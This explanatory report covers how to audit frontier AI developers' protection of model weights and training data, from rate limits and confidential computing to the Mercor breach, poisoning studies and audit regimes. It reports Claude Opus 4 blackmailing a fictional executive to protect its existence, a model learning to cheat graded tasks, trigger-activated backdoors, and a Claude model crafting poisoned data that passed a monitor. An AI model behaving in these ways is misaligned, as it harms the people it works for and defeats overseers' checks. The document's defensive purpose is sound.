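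Experts disagree about the SL4 limit, which would let a site with a 2-terabyte model send out 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 billion tokens at four bytes each. A million customers would each get 25,000 tokens a year, or roughly 19,000 words. A popular chatbot could not operate that way, so opponents of the limit have a good case when it comes to public services. Supporters have a better case for internal research, where a few dozen people mostly need charts, test scores and short samples of text.

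Limits set for each account or site can add up to more than anyone intended. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. Together those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, 30 times the SL3 limit in the table. If 20 sites each hold a copy of a model and each may release 5 per cent of it a year, an intruder in all of them could collect the equivalent of the whole model in a year. The auditor should add up the allowances for all accounts and sites.

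The limit itself is easy to check by timing a transfer. At 1 megabyte per second, a 5-gigabyte file of random data should take about 83 minutes to cross the boundary. If it arrives in ten minutes, either the limit doesn't work or the file took a route the limit doesn't cover.

The method assumes that the weights are much larger than anything the company needs to send out. If small models become dangerous enough to need the same protection, rate limits may no longer be practical.

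### Approval, monitoring and insiders

At SL3, two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each full copy of the weights. It is better for an auditor to start from the copies that exist and check that each one was approved, because the approval forms cover only the copies that somebody asked permission to make.

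A complete set of approvals may still show that nobody is really checking requests. The approver may always be the requester's subordinate, or may sign within seconds of every request. The auditor should also count how often staff have used the emergency override. A company that needs it every week has in practice gone back to one-person approval. NIST suggests rotating approvers, because two people who always work together may start to collude.

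Monitoring has to cover authorized users as well as intruders. The benchmark combines automatic alerts for signs such as a sudden rise in traffic with staff who read samples of what goes in and out. The monitoring software should add up activity across a user's sessions and across users, since a thief may split a large transfer into many small ones. The company should also keep a read-only reference copy of the software that protects the weights and regularly compare it with what is running. A difference may be an innocent mistake, but an unexplained one is a failure.

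The auditor can pick a date and ask for that day's logs, every alert they produced, and the name of whoever handled each one. Missing hours are a bad sign, and so is an alert that nobody opened for a week. Administrators should not be able to edit the logs of their own actions. The company also needs to keep logs for a long time because, according to RAND, most state-backed and similarly persistent intruders go unnoticed for years. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days may never learn what those intruders took.

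Some companies also leave a decoy, such as a fake weights file that no employee has reason to open, and treat any attempt to do so as a warning sign. Many of the experts thought decoys were ineffective, so an auditor should not treat their absence as a serious weakness.

The insider programme has to address the risk from employees with authorized access. RAND recommends background checks for everyone and thorough screening every six months for people who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. If 150 people are on that list, the company should have about 300 completed screenings from the past year. This is stricter than the SL5 draft, which repeats screening only every 13 months for its most trusted staff but combines it with intensive monitoring. A company may choose either schedule, but if it chooses the 13-month one, it should also adopt the intensive monitoring.

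In a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases. A good system for employees to report concerns would therefore give the company a chance to catch some thieves early, but in most cases there may be nothing to report. The auditor should ask several employees, away from their managers, whom they would tell about a suspicious request. If a company with thousands of staff gets no reports in a year, employees probably don't know about the system or don't trust it. Loyal employees also need training, because an outside recruiter can lie about whom he works for and what he wants.

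### Suppliers and independent layers

A supplier that can reach the weights, or the systems that guard them, needs security as good as the developer's. RAND points to the 2022 breach of Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. Attackers entered through one of Okta's suppliers and gained access to 366 companies, none of which could have prevented the breach by improving its own passwords.

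The auditor needs a list of suppliers sorted by which systems each can reach, because a small firm that maintains the cooling system may have a more dangerous connection than a large software vendor. For each important supplier, the developer should have a recent assessment by someone who examined that supplier's systems, a contract that requires prompt notice of breaches, and a record of its access. A supplier that has only filled in a questionnaire about itself has not shown that its security matches the developer's. A remote-support account that stays open between repairs would be another common sign of failure.

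Responsibility often becomes unclear when a developer rents the computers it uses. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes a draft NIST guide, open for comment until September 25, 2026, that divides responsibility among the data centre's operator, its tenants and the model's owner. The draft is voluntary and puts most emphasis on operators. An auditor can use the same division by asking the developer and the operator separately who performs each control, since nobody performs a control that each assigns to the other.

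SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence. RAND defines a layer as independent if it should remain secure even after an attacker has completely defeated all the others. Testers must attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails the test, even though the other layer would have stopped the theft. This is strict, but a company that relied on the remaining layer would have no protection if that layer also failed.

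Two security products do not necessarily provide two independent layers of protection. Suppose that each of two defences fails in 10 per cent of attacks. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in 1 per cent. But if one administrator's account can switch off both, and attackers capture that account in 5 per cent of attacks, both fail in almost 6 per cent. The auditor should ask what each layer depends on, including its login system, administrators and supplier. Any dependency the two layers share is a reason to count them as one.

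### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing protects them while the model runs. It uses part of the hardware as a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that neither the rest of the machine nor its administrator can read. Before it receives any secrets, the hardware produces a signed record of its identity and the software it has loaded. In a step called remote attestation, the owner's key server checks this record, and it releases the key only if the record matches what the owner expects.

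The experts consulted in 2024 overwhelmingly agreed that running models in a sealed area of hardware was an important next step for weight security, though the technology for AI chips was not yet ready for routine use. RAND included it in the SL4 benchmark with three conditions: the sealed area must resist physical attack, the key that encrypts the weights must be created there and never leave, and the area must run only approved code and output only the model's response.

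A supplier's certificate that a chip supports confidential computing does not prove that a particular data centre has set it up properly. A better test is to alter one of the approved programs slightly and try to start it. The system should refuse to supply the weights. If the model runs anyway, the company is not using the feature properly. Even a perfect set-up leaves the model's normal answers exposed, so it cannot prevent distillation.

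### What SL4 and SL5 add

Because a state may be able to defeat ordinary software, the higher benchmarks require the most important protections to be in hardware and the weights to be isolated more strictly.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place for the weights | A few central locations on dedicated machines | Physically separate set-ups with a few defined connections | An isolated network, or sealed devices built for AI |
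| Way in and out | Restricted software | Special hardware that cannot run arbitrary code | As SL4, with outside connections to an isolated network only for critical production work |
| Independent layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Security team | 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is more | About 100 or more | No new figure |
| Sensitive changes | Two approvals and a security review | A wait of about 24 hours, so that others can object | Nobody works on the system alone |
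| Lost encryption keys | No special rule | No special rule | No recovery; the data is lost |

RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4. An SL4 company must also let its security team overrule product managers, which an auditor can test by asking for examples. If the team has never delayed a launch, it may not have that power in practice. The SL5 rule on lost keys removes the emergency "break glass" access that worried the experts, but a mistake could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

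The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes a design for SL5. A company would train, study and internally run its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, "weight enclaves" would hold the weights and the few systems that must read them. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there, so a researcher could not open the weights and run ad hoc experiments on them. AI models could still write and run experiments, but in confined environments outside the enclaves.

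Each enclave must fit in one facility. The isolated network may connect several sites only if traffic between them passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. No enclave may connect directly to another over a network. Anything too large for an enclave's outgoing limit must travel on encrypted storage devices, which makes it hard to train one model in several places. Exchanging 2 terabytes once a day between two sites would require an average of 23 megabytes per second, 23 times the limit in the earlier example.

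The buildings would follow many of the rules for rooms in which US intelligence agencies handle secrets. They would have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes required them. People would enter through a chamber with two interlocking doors. Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so the walls need shielding. The racks in the enclaves need stronger shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, across a wide range of frequencies.

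Accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, are a harder problem. The draft requires chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host, the ordinary computer that gives them instructions. A chip must be able to deny the host access to its memory, encrypt its traffic with other chips, reject unsigned code and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depended on the host's processor for some of these protections, and that manufacturers did not promise that their chips would withstand physical attacks. Hardware also needs a way to stop an attacker from leaking data by combining approved operations that are harmless on their own.

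Designing such features takes years, so developers have to ask chip makers for them before chip designs are final. When the chips arrive, the buyer should test a sample by trying to read protected memory from the host and to install unsigned software, and confirm that both attempts fail.

### What is still unsettled about SL5

Nobody can yet certify that a company meets the SL5 draft, because the draft is incomplete. Version 0.1 covers only the measures that need years of preparation, and the rest will come from existing government rules. The draft doesn't set a figure for the outgoing data limit, which depends on the attacker and the size of the model. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or whether any encrypted long-distance link is safe from the most capable states. If such links are unsafe, companies may have to train each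 of their most sensitive models at a single site.

The draft lets the company's own chief security officer or site manager approve a facility, and asks whether this gives enough assurance. It probably does not, because both work for people who want the facility open. Until a government or another independent body inspects these facilities, an auditor should treat the company's approval as a claim to check.

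*The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the current course, companies will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

Work on running finished models securely has progressed further. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies can now build SL5 facilities for this purpose with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects some of them with devices that let data flow in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check critical components. The facilities have fixed software, few connections and very limited entry, so the report recommends them for national security, emergency services and trials.

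Those limits make the design unsuitable for most research, and the design protects only models that have finished training. A company that announces an SL5 data centre may have trained the model it keeps there in an SL3 one, so an auditor should ask where the weights were on every day since training began.

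## Checking the protection of training data

A developer produces its weights on machines it controls, but gets most of its training data from outside sources such as websites, publishers and companies that hire people to write examples. Many of these sources still have copies, and any of them could have altered the data before the developer collected it. RAND's security levels cover only the secrecy of weights, so training data needs a separate check.

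A check of how training data is protected has to cover integrity as well as secrecy. Data has integrity if nobody has altered it without permission. Encrypting a dataset keeps it secret but doesn't remove poisoned data that was already in it when it arrived. A copy of Wikipedia, for example, doesn't need to be secret but may contain an attacker's edits.

Good practice is less settled for data than for weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 experts and leaders in industry, government and research. It warns that AI systems will attract more data poisoning as they become more valuable, yet none of the ten priorities that ranked highest for importance is mainly about training data.

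### Six kinds of training data

| Kind of data | Harm that usually dominates | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Tampering, because anyone can publish text that a developer may collect | Records of what the company collected, where and when |
| Licensed works | A leak, which costs the owner sales and may cost the developer its licence | Who can read full copies, and when the licence requires deletion |
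| Personal data | Exposure of the people it describes | Whether the company needs to keep it |
| Contractors' work | Theft by a rival, who gets costly examples and the instructions behind them | The contractor's own systems |
| Practice tasks | Faulty or altered tasks that reward a model for cheating | Whether the grading program accepts wrong solutions |
| Hazardous technical material | Misuse by whoever obtains it | How many copies exist and who can open them |

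Public text can damage a model even when nobody intends it to, so a developer can't assume that text is harmless just because it is public. In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in up to 96 per cent of test scenarios that threatened its goals or existence. In May 2026 the company traced this behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*.

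The program that grades a practice task matters as much as the question. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst practice tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers made the request look like a graded task. An intruder who loosened a few grading programs might therefore change a model's behaviour without altering any text, so the company should protect those programs as part of the training data.

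When developers filter hazardous technical material, such as detailed work on dangerous viruses, out of training data, the removed documents form a collection that is more useful to a criminal than the scattered originals. That collection needs stronger protection than the dataset it came from. Some developers may prefer to keep the material in the dataset. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists research on confining dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model's weights, which the developer can remove after training. A developer using that method would still have to guard the documents.

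### Keeping the data secret

The limits on outgoing traffic that protect weights do little to protect training data. Suppose a developer has paid for 20,000 expert-written examples of about 12 kilobytes each. The whole set is 240 megabytes, which a thief could copy in four minutes at 1 megabyte per second. The developer has to keep the data secret by letting few people read it, keeping few copies and logging access well.

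The main official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, such as defence contractors, so a frontier developer should treat its advice as a minimum. It recommends sorting data by sensitivity, then matching encryption and access to each class. Where possible, a company should replace personal details with realistic substitutes before training. A model's output should generally have the same classification as its input data.

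A contractor who writes medical questions needs to see the question she is working on, and perhaps a few earlier ones, but not all 20,000 in the dataset. The auditor can log in with an ordinary contractor's account and try to download the whole dataset. If the download succeeds, the company is not enforcing its access policy.

Supplier contracts should say which data the supplier holds, which subcontractors may handle it, how soon the supplier must report a breach and when it must delete its copy, and should give the developer a right to inspect. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to rank suppliers by how critical they are, assess them continuously and make them pass the same security terms on to their own subcontractors. They recommend checking as far down as fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. An auditor can pick one training example and ask the developer to name every company whose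 systems it passed through, because a developer that can name only the first has probably never checked the others.

How long a supplier keeps data often matters more than how well it protects it. Suppose a supplier scans the passports of 1,000 new contractors a month. A thief could steal about 3,000 scans if the supplier deletes each one after three months, but 36,000 after three years if it never deletes any. The supplier could often delete the scan the same day and keep only a note that it checked the passport.

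Deleted data also has to be removed from backups and reused drives. The agencies advise companies to erase a drive securely before reusing or discarding it, either by overwriting it or by destroying the key to its encrypted contents. To check that deletion works, the auditor can choose a record that the supplier should have deleted two months ago and search for it everywhere, including in backups. Deleting a record does not remove what a trained model has memorised from it, so it is better to remove unnecessary personal data before training.

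The supplier's logs should show who opened which records, and how many. With such logs, a company can tell people after a breach whether a thief copied their passports, instead of telling them only that a thief may have.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor supplies training data from experts in fields such as medicine and law, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026). In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, published on April 2, 2026, Nolan reported that Mercor had confirmed a security breach that might have exposed company and user data.

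The attackers got in through software used by a supplier, Mercor. The software, LiteLLM, is a free library that connects programs to AI models from different companies. In March, the attackers used a LiteLLM maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public store of Python software. The malicious code exposed passwords and keys. Those versions were available for only about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. But an AI-generated summary in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) puts the damage at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated software pipelines.

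Mercor confirmed that the breach came through LiteLLM, said it was one of thousands of affected companies and hired outside investigators. It did not confirm how much data it had lost. The figure of about four terabytes comes from a group using the name Lapsus$, which said it was selling the data. *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist*, a blog post, divides the total into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of files, including video interviews, passport scans and US Social Security numbers. These parts do add up to about four terabytes, but a seller has reason to exaggerate, so an auditor should treat the list as an allegation.

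It is also uncertain who did it. Particle.news' *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM Supply-Chain Breach* reports that researchers suspected a criminal group called TeamPCP of the LiteLLM attack, while the claim of responsibility carried the Lapsus$ name. One group may have stolen the keys and another used them.

The training methods of Mercor's customers would have been the most valuable loss in the breach. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) treats them as exposed. But Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack* reports that OpenAI was still investigating whether any of its proprietary training data had been exposed. Mercor's files do seem to have revealed something about its customers, since outsiders later used details from the breach to guess where to find Claude Mythos Preview.

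Meta paused its projects with Mercor, which left some contractors unable to log hours. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated, and Anthropic also investigated. Contractors sued, and The Next Web describes a class action affecting more than 40,000 people. Meta's pause kept new data out of Mercor's system while nobody knew whether it was secure, but could not recover anything already stolen. OpenAI's decision to continue was reasonable only if it had evidence that the intruders were gone and that Mercor had replaced every key. An auditor at either company should ask what evidence the company had when it decided.

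A simple precaution is to wait a day before installing new versions of outside software. Given the 40-minute window, a company that did this would probably never have received the malicious versions. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so somebody needs the authority to make exceptions.

The reports describe theft and do not mention altered data. But a stolen key that lets an intruder read a storage system may also let them write to it. The security company Halborn (2026) adds that knowing how OpenAI collects training data could help attackers poison it. To rule out tampering with files they had already received, Mercor's customers would need a reliable record of what those files contained before the breach.

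### Provenance, hashes and quarantine

A provenance record shows where each piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not change old ones. Whoever revises a dataset signs the revision, so nobody can alter the data unnoticed.

The auditor should test these records in both directions. For each of 20 training examples chosen at random, the company should be able to name the website or contractor it came from, the date and every later edit. The company should also be able to list every model trained on a given supplier's data. A Mercor customer that needed three weeks to produce that list would not have known during that time which of its models to examine.

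Companies use cryptographic hashes to detect changes to training data. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file gives a different code. The company calculates the hash when the data arrives and again before training. If the codes differ, the file has changed. The original code must be stored where intruders cannot reach it, or they can replace it along with the file. A matching hash doesn't mean that the data was good when it arrived.

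Hashes work well against an attack called split-view poisoning. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. When a website's domain expires, an attacker can buy it and put up different pictures. According to the agencies, about $1,000 often buys control of enough of a dataset to poison it, and in some cases $60 is enough. An OC1 amateur could afford that. If the dataset's compiler publishes a hash of each original picture, the developer can discard any download that doesn't match.

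Hashes do not protect against frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a page just before someone copies it. Wikipedia publishes snapshots twice a month at predictable times, and researchers estimated that attackers could get malicious edits into as much as 6.5 per cent of its content. The altered snapshot would still match its hash, because the edits were made before the hash was computed. The agencies suggest copying pages in random order or freezing edits until reviewers have seen them. Only Wikipedia can do either, so a developer has to wait for a snapshot that someone trustworthy has checked.

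Pages collected directly from the web are even harder to check because they have no trusted original and keep changing. The agencies suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many separate sites. They advise organisations not to use such data if they cannot check it properly.

The SL5 draft adds a quarantine: all outside data first enters a staging area that is physically separate from the company's internal systems, and stays there until screening clears it. The company records which version of the screening software examined each batch, so it can rescan the batch when the software improves. An auditor can test the quarantine by putting a harmless marked file in the staging area, asking an engineer to include it in a training run without screening it, and checking that the system blocks the attempt.

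### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

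The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half the models, including all those in the two largest sizes, received about 20 tokens of data per weight, so the larger models saw far more clean text. The other half, all in the two smaller sizes, received half or double that amount per weight. Each dataset also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. The behaviour in this case was harmless, since the model would only produce gibberish after seeing the phrase.

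The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is and is high for gibberish. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

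Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the backdoor worked. The model did about as well on standard tests as one without the backdoor, so ordinary testing would not have revealed it.

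The number 250 may not hold for frontier models, which have far more than 13 billion weights. The models trained from scratch learned only simple behaviours, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safeguards. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

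The researchers also put the poisoned documents directly into the datasets, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's collection and filtering. Anthropic thinks getting documents into the training data was always the main obstacle, more than the number needed. But Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that edits to Wikipedia alone could poison about 0.27 per cent of a widely used training dataset, roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough for their largest model.

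### Why a larger dataset does not dilute the threat

Under the old assumption, an attacker who needed 0.1 per cent of the data would have had to plant 260 million tokens to poison the 13-billion-weight model, or about 155,000 documents of the average length used in the study. In the experiment, 250 documents were enough. If the pattern continues, an attacker would still need only about 250 to poison a dataset ten times as large, and that dataset would draw on more websites where the attacker could plant them.

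More data also makes poisoned documents harder to find. Suppose a dataset has 200 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a screening program catches 90 per cent of the poisoned documents while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the clean ones. It flags 225 poisoned documents and about 200,000 clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 890 is poisoned. At a minute each, reviewing them takes more than 3,300 hours. If the dataset were ten times as large but still had 250 poisoned documents, the program would flag the same 225 along with about two million clean ones.

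Small datasets are easier to check by hand. If 250 of 20,000 expert-written examples contain poison, a random sample of 200 has about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one. If the 200-million-document set also contains 250 poisoned documents, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance. Spot checks are worthwhile for contractors' work and nearly useless for scraped text. Even when a sample includes poison, the check helps only if the reviewer recognises it.

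The agencies' 2025 guidance is out of date in suggesting that developers add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples when there are few of them. Adding clean data did not help in the study published five months later, even though there were few poisoned samples.

Adding clean data can even make matters worse, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026). In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers that another copy of the model had written for a user called Michael, under instructions to answer only in German. The lists contained no German words, and the trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German in 72 per cent of tests that mentioned Michael and in none of the others.

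They explain this with a simple regression model. In simplified form, let *a* be how strongly the model connects German with number lists, and *b* how strongly it connects German with Michael. Every poisoned example contains both, so training establishes only that

a + b = 1.

Training tends to put most of the weight on *a*, so nothing happens when Michael asks for a story. The clean lists aren't linked to German, which pushes *a* towards 0 and therefore *b* towards 1. The model learns from the clean examples that the name is what matters.

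The effect needs a trigger, a minimum number of poisoned examples and clean data that closely resembles them. Clarke and colleagues demonstrated it only in small models, mostly language models fine-tuned on datasets they built themselves. It is still a serious problem for companies that screen each supplier's data separately, because a batch that looks harmless when tested alone may become harmful in the final mixture. These companies should also examine the mixture and test a small model trained on it.

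### How far to trust screening

Screening can also miss data written to deceive it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., October 2026) reports that a Claude model, given enough attempts, produced training data that passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses and still made a small research model misbehave. The Claude model could test its attempts against the monitor, which most outsiders can't do, so a company should guard its screening software as carefully as the data. Anthropic has other defences besides such monitors.

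In their official guidance, the NSA and its partners call data filtering a "best-effort endeavor" and say it is impractical to prescribe exact methods. They want suppliers to certify that their data contains no *known* compromised material, but an honest supplier can do this and still deliver poisoned data that nobody has discovered. They also suggest that a sudden change in a model's performance points to an attack and a gradual one to ordinary ageing, but a backdoor causes neither until someone uses its trigger.

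Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and they leave open whether reliable detection is possible. Their draft requires people to review data that the software flags or cannot classify, but lets a company review only a sample of that data. It does not require anyone to review data that the software passes with confidence, which is where a skilled attacker's work would be.

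The auditor should ask for measured detection rates and reject any claim that a dataset is clean because it passed screening. The auditor can also reasonably ask how the company would recover from poisoned data. The company should keep checkpoints from before each major new source of data entered training, with hashes to show that nobody has altered them. If a supplier turns out to have delivered poisoned data, the company can go back to the last checkpoint from before that data entered training and train again without that supplier's data. For data that entered early in pre-training, this could mean repeating most of a run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a good reason to add the least trusted sources last.

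## Testing and auditing the precautions

Auditors can identify the controls that protect a company's weights and training data, but they have a harder time establishing whether those controls would stop a thief. How reliable their conclusion is depends on who the auditors are, what the company let them see and whether anyone tried to break in.

### Six kinds of evidence

The table runs from the evidence a badly protected company could most easily produce to the evidence it would find hardest to produce.

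| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The company's public statement | Its aims and the attackers it has in mind | That any control exists |
| Its own assessment against a list of controls | Gaps it knows about | Gaps it missed or preferred not to record |
| An outsider's review of its documents | Contradictions and weak reasoning | Whether staff do what the documents say |
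| An outsider's audit of live systems | Whether the sampled controls worked that day | Whether they would stop a skilled attacker |
| An outside attack without inside knowledge | A real way in, if the attack succeeds | Much at all, if the attack fails |
| An outside attack with access to design and code | Weaknesses that a patient attacker or an insider would find | How the system would fare against attackers better than the testers |

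A company that runs attack exercises still needs audits. If it stopped screening new employees, an auditor could find that out from personnel records in an hour, but testers who broke into its network would not.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists protecting weights from theft as one of the standard's aims. Readers can hold the company to that aim, but they can't tell from the document whether it has succeeded. Outsiders can still check such public statements for contradictions. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are at most as secure as the computing companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which the essay takes to include teams at those hosts. It concludes that Anthropic probably could not, and so was probably breaking its own policy. Anthropic's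 deputy security chief replied in a note that the essay's author found hard to interpret. The essay is right that weights are no more secure than their hosts, but only someone who has examined the hosting arrangements can say whether a host's employees could reach the weights.

Testers need access to the design and code because they have much less time than a serious attacker. On RAND's scale, a leading state-backed group may spend a year and $10 million on one routine operation. A company that hires testers for three weeks can make up part of the difference by giving them network diagrams, source code and an ordinary employee's account. Real attackers can start with some of this access too, although managers sometimes object that they would not. Attackers often steal employees' passwords, and a disgruntled engineer already has the code.

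In 2024 RAND listed outside attack exercises, known as red-teaming, among the measures that developers should adopt urgently.

### What a failed attack proves

A successful test attack proves that a way in exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the precautions work. If attackers of a given capability would succeed in one operation out of five, a single test attack at that level will fail 80 per cent of the time.

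To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one operation in 20 would succeed, a company needs to see 59 independent attacks fail in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Nobody will pay for 59 attacks that each take ten professionals several months, so no company can demonstrate SL3 by attack exercises alone. But it can test individual steps of an attack that many times. Trying 59 ways of moving a dummy file past the limit on outgoing data might take a few days.

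The number of flaws that testers find is also hard to interpret without an estimate of how many they missed. One way to estimate this is to hire two teams that do not talk to each other. If the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, including five that the first team found, the second team has found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it also found about a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 60 in total. The teams have found 30 of them, so about 30 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the flaws that are easiest to find.

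A reviewer should ask for the testers' full report, not the company's summary, and first check the rules of the exercise for which systems were off limits, what access the testers started with, how long they had and whether the defenders knew they were coming. A test that excluded suppliers' software provides no evidence about break-ins through suppliers. The reviewer should also check that somebody tried the successful attacks again after the company repaired the flaws.

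### What audits found after self-assessment

American regulators have twice relied on organisations to assess their own security and then sent auditors to check it. Mitch and colleagues describe both cases in their 2025 comparison of security regimes.

The first concerns HIPAA, the US law that protects patients' health information. It covers more than a million healthcare providers, insurers and related organisations. In the law's early years, the US health department relied mainly on their self-assessments and rarely audited anyone except after a complaint or breach. When it began auditing a sample on its own initiative, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

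The Defense Department likewise let contractors attest that they met its cybersecurity rules. In 2019 auditors examined a sample of contractors and found that they did not apply the rules consistently. Some had no multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. Some managed known software flaws badly or failed to protect sensitive government information. The department now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment before winning a contract.

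Some of the organisations lacked the experts to assess themselves properly, so neither case shows that the organisations lied. A frontier developer has plenty of experts, so it is less likely to misunderstand a requirement, but it has a stronger reason to hurry. The two cases are good evidence against relying on self-assessment, but weaker evidence that audits prevent theft, because Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on security performance to say which regimes protect best.

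Audits can fail too. Between 2010 and 2023 the health department's investigative staff fell by 30 per cent, to 60 people at one point, while breaches and complaints rose. In 2024 the department's inspector general found that its audits were too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic records. In the payment card industry, researchers tested the scanning tools used to help decide which businesses get security certificates. Some tools missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates. A regulator can check AI auditors in a similar way, by planting a few known weaknesses in a test system and counting how many each auditor finds.

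### Four ways to organise the checks

Mitch and colleagues set out four options for the United States. They drew on the older regimes and on 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The ratings in the table are their judgements, not measurements.

| Option | Who must take part | Who checks | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
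| Standards that the government enforces | Every developer of high-risk models | Auditors and inspectors, plus government teams that attack the systems | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to federal agencies | Independent assessors, with regular scans | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that choose to join | Independent assessors, with regular scans | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
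| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | No required check | Low | Low | Low |

The first option would need a new act of Congress and a new institute in the Commerce Department. It is the only one of the four that would test every high-risk developer against something like a state attacker, because private testers cannot match a state's resources or its secret knowledge of other states' methods. It would also cost the industry the most.

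The second option works through federal purchasing, so a developer could avoid it by giving up federal business. If the rules were too strict, too few developers would apply. The industry body in the third option would face the same difficulty and would have less to offer its members, although companies may take rules more seriously if they helped write them. The electricity industry tried voluntary standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them until Congress made enforcement possible in 2005.

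Under the fourth option, the government would help write standards, share intelligence and give developers more access to its attack teams and personnel vetting. This would improve security at companies where it is already good, but a company with poor security could decline the help.

Mitch and colleagues think policymakers should make the choice based on their own view of how dangerous the models are. If a theft could cause a catastrophe for people outside the company, the case for the first option is strongest, because the others let the most careless developer stay out. The shortage of health investigators is less of an obstacle here, since there are only a few frontier developers. Sixty inspectors can check almost none of a million organisations, but they could be split into teams of ten for six companies.

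### The ratings reported in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, according to two unnamed people familiar with the matter (ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026)). Daily Sabah noted that Reuters could not independently verify the report.

Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen thinks stopping a state such as China would require isolated networks, tighter control of suppliers and access for fewer employees, all of which could slow research. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies "should frankly be required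 to do a lot more".

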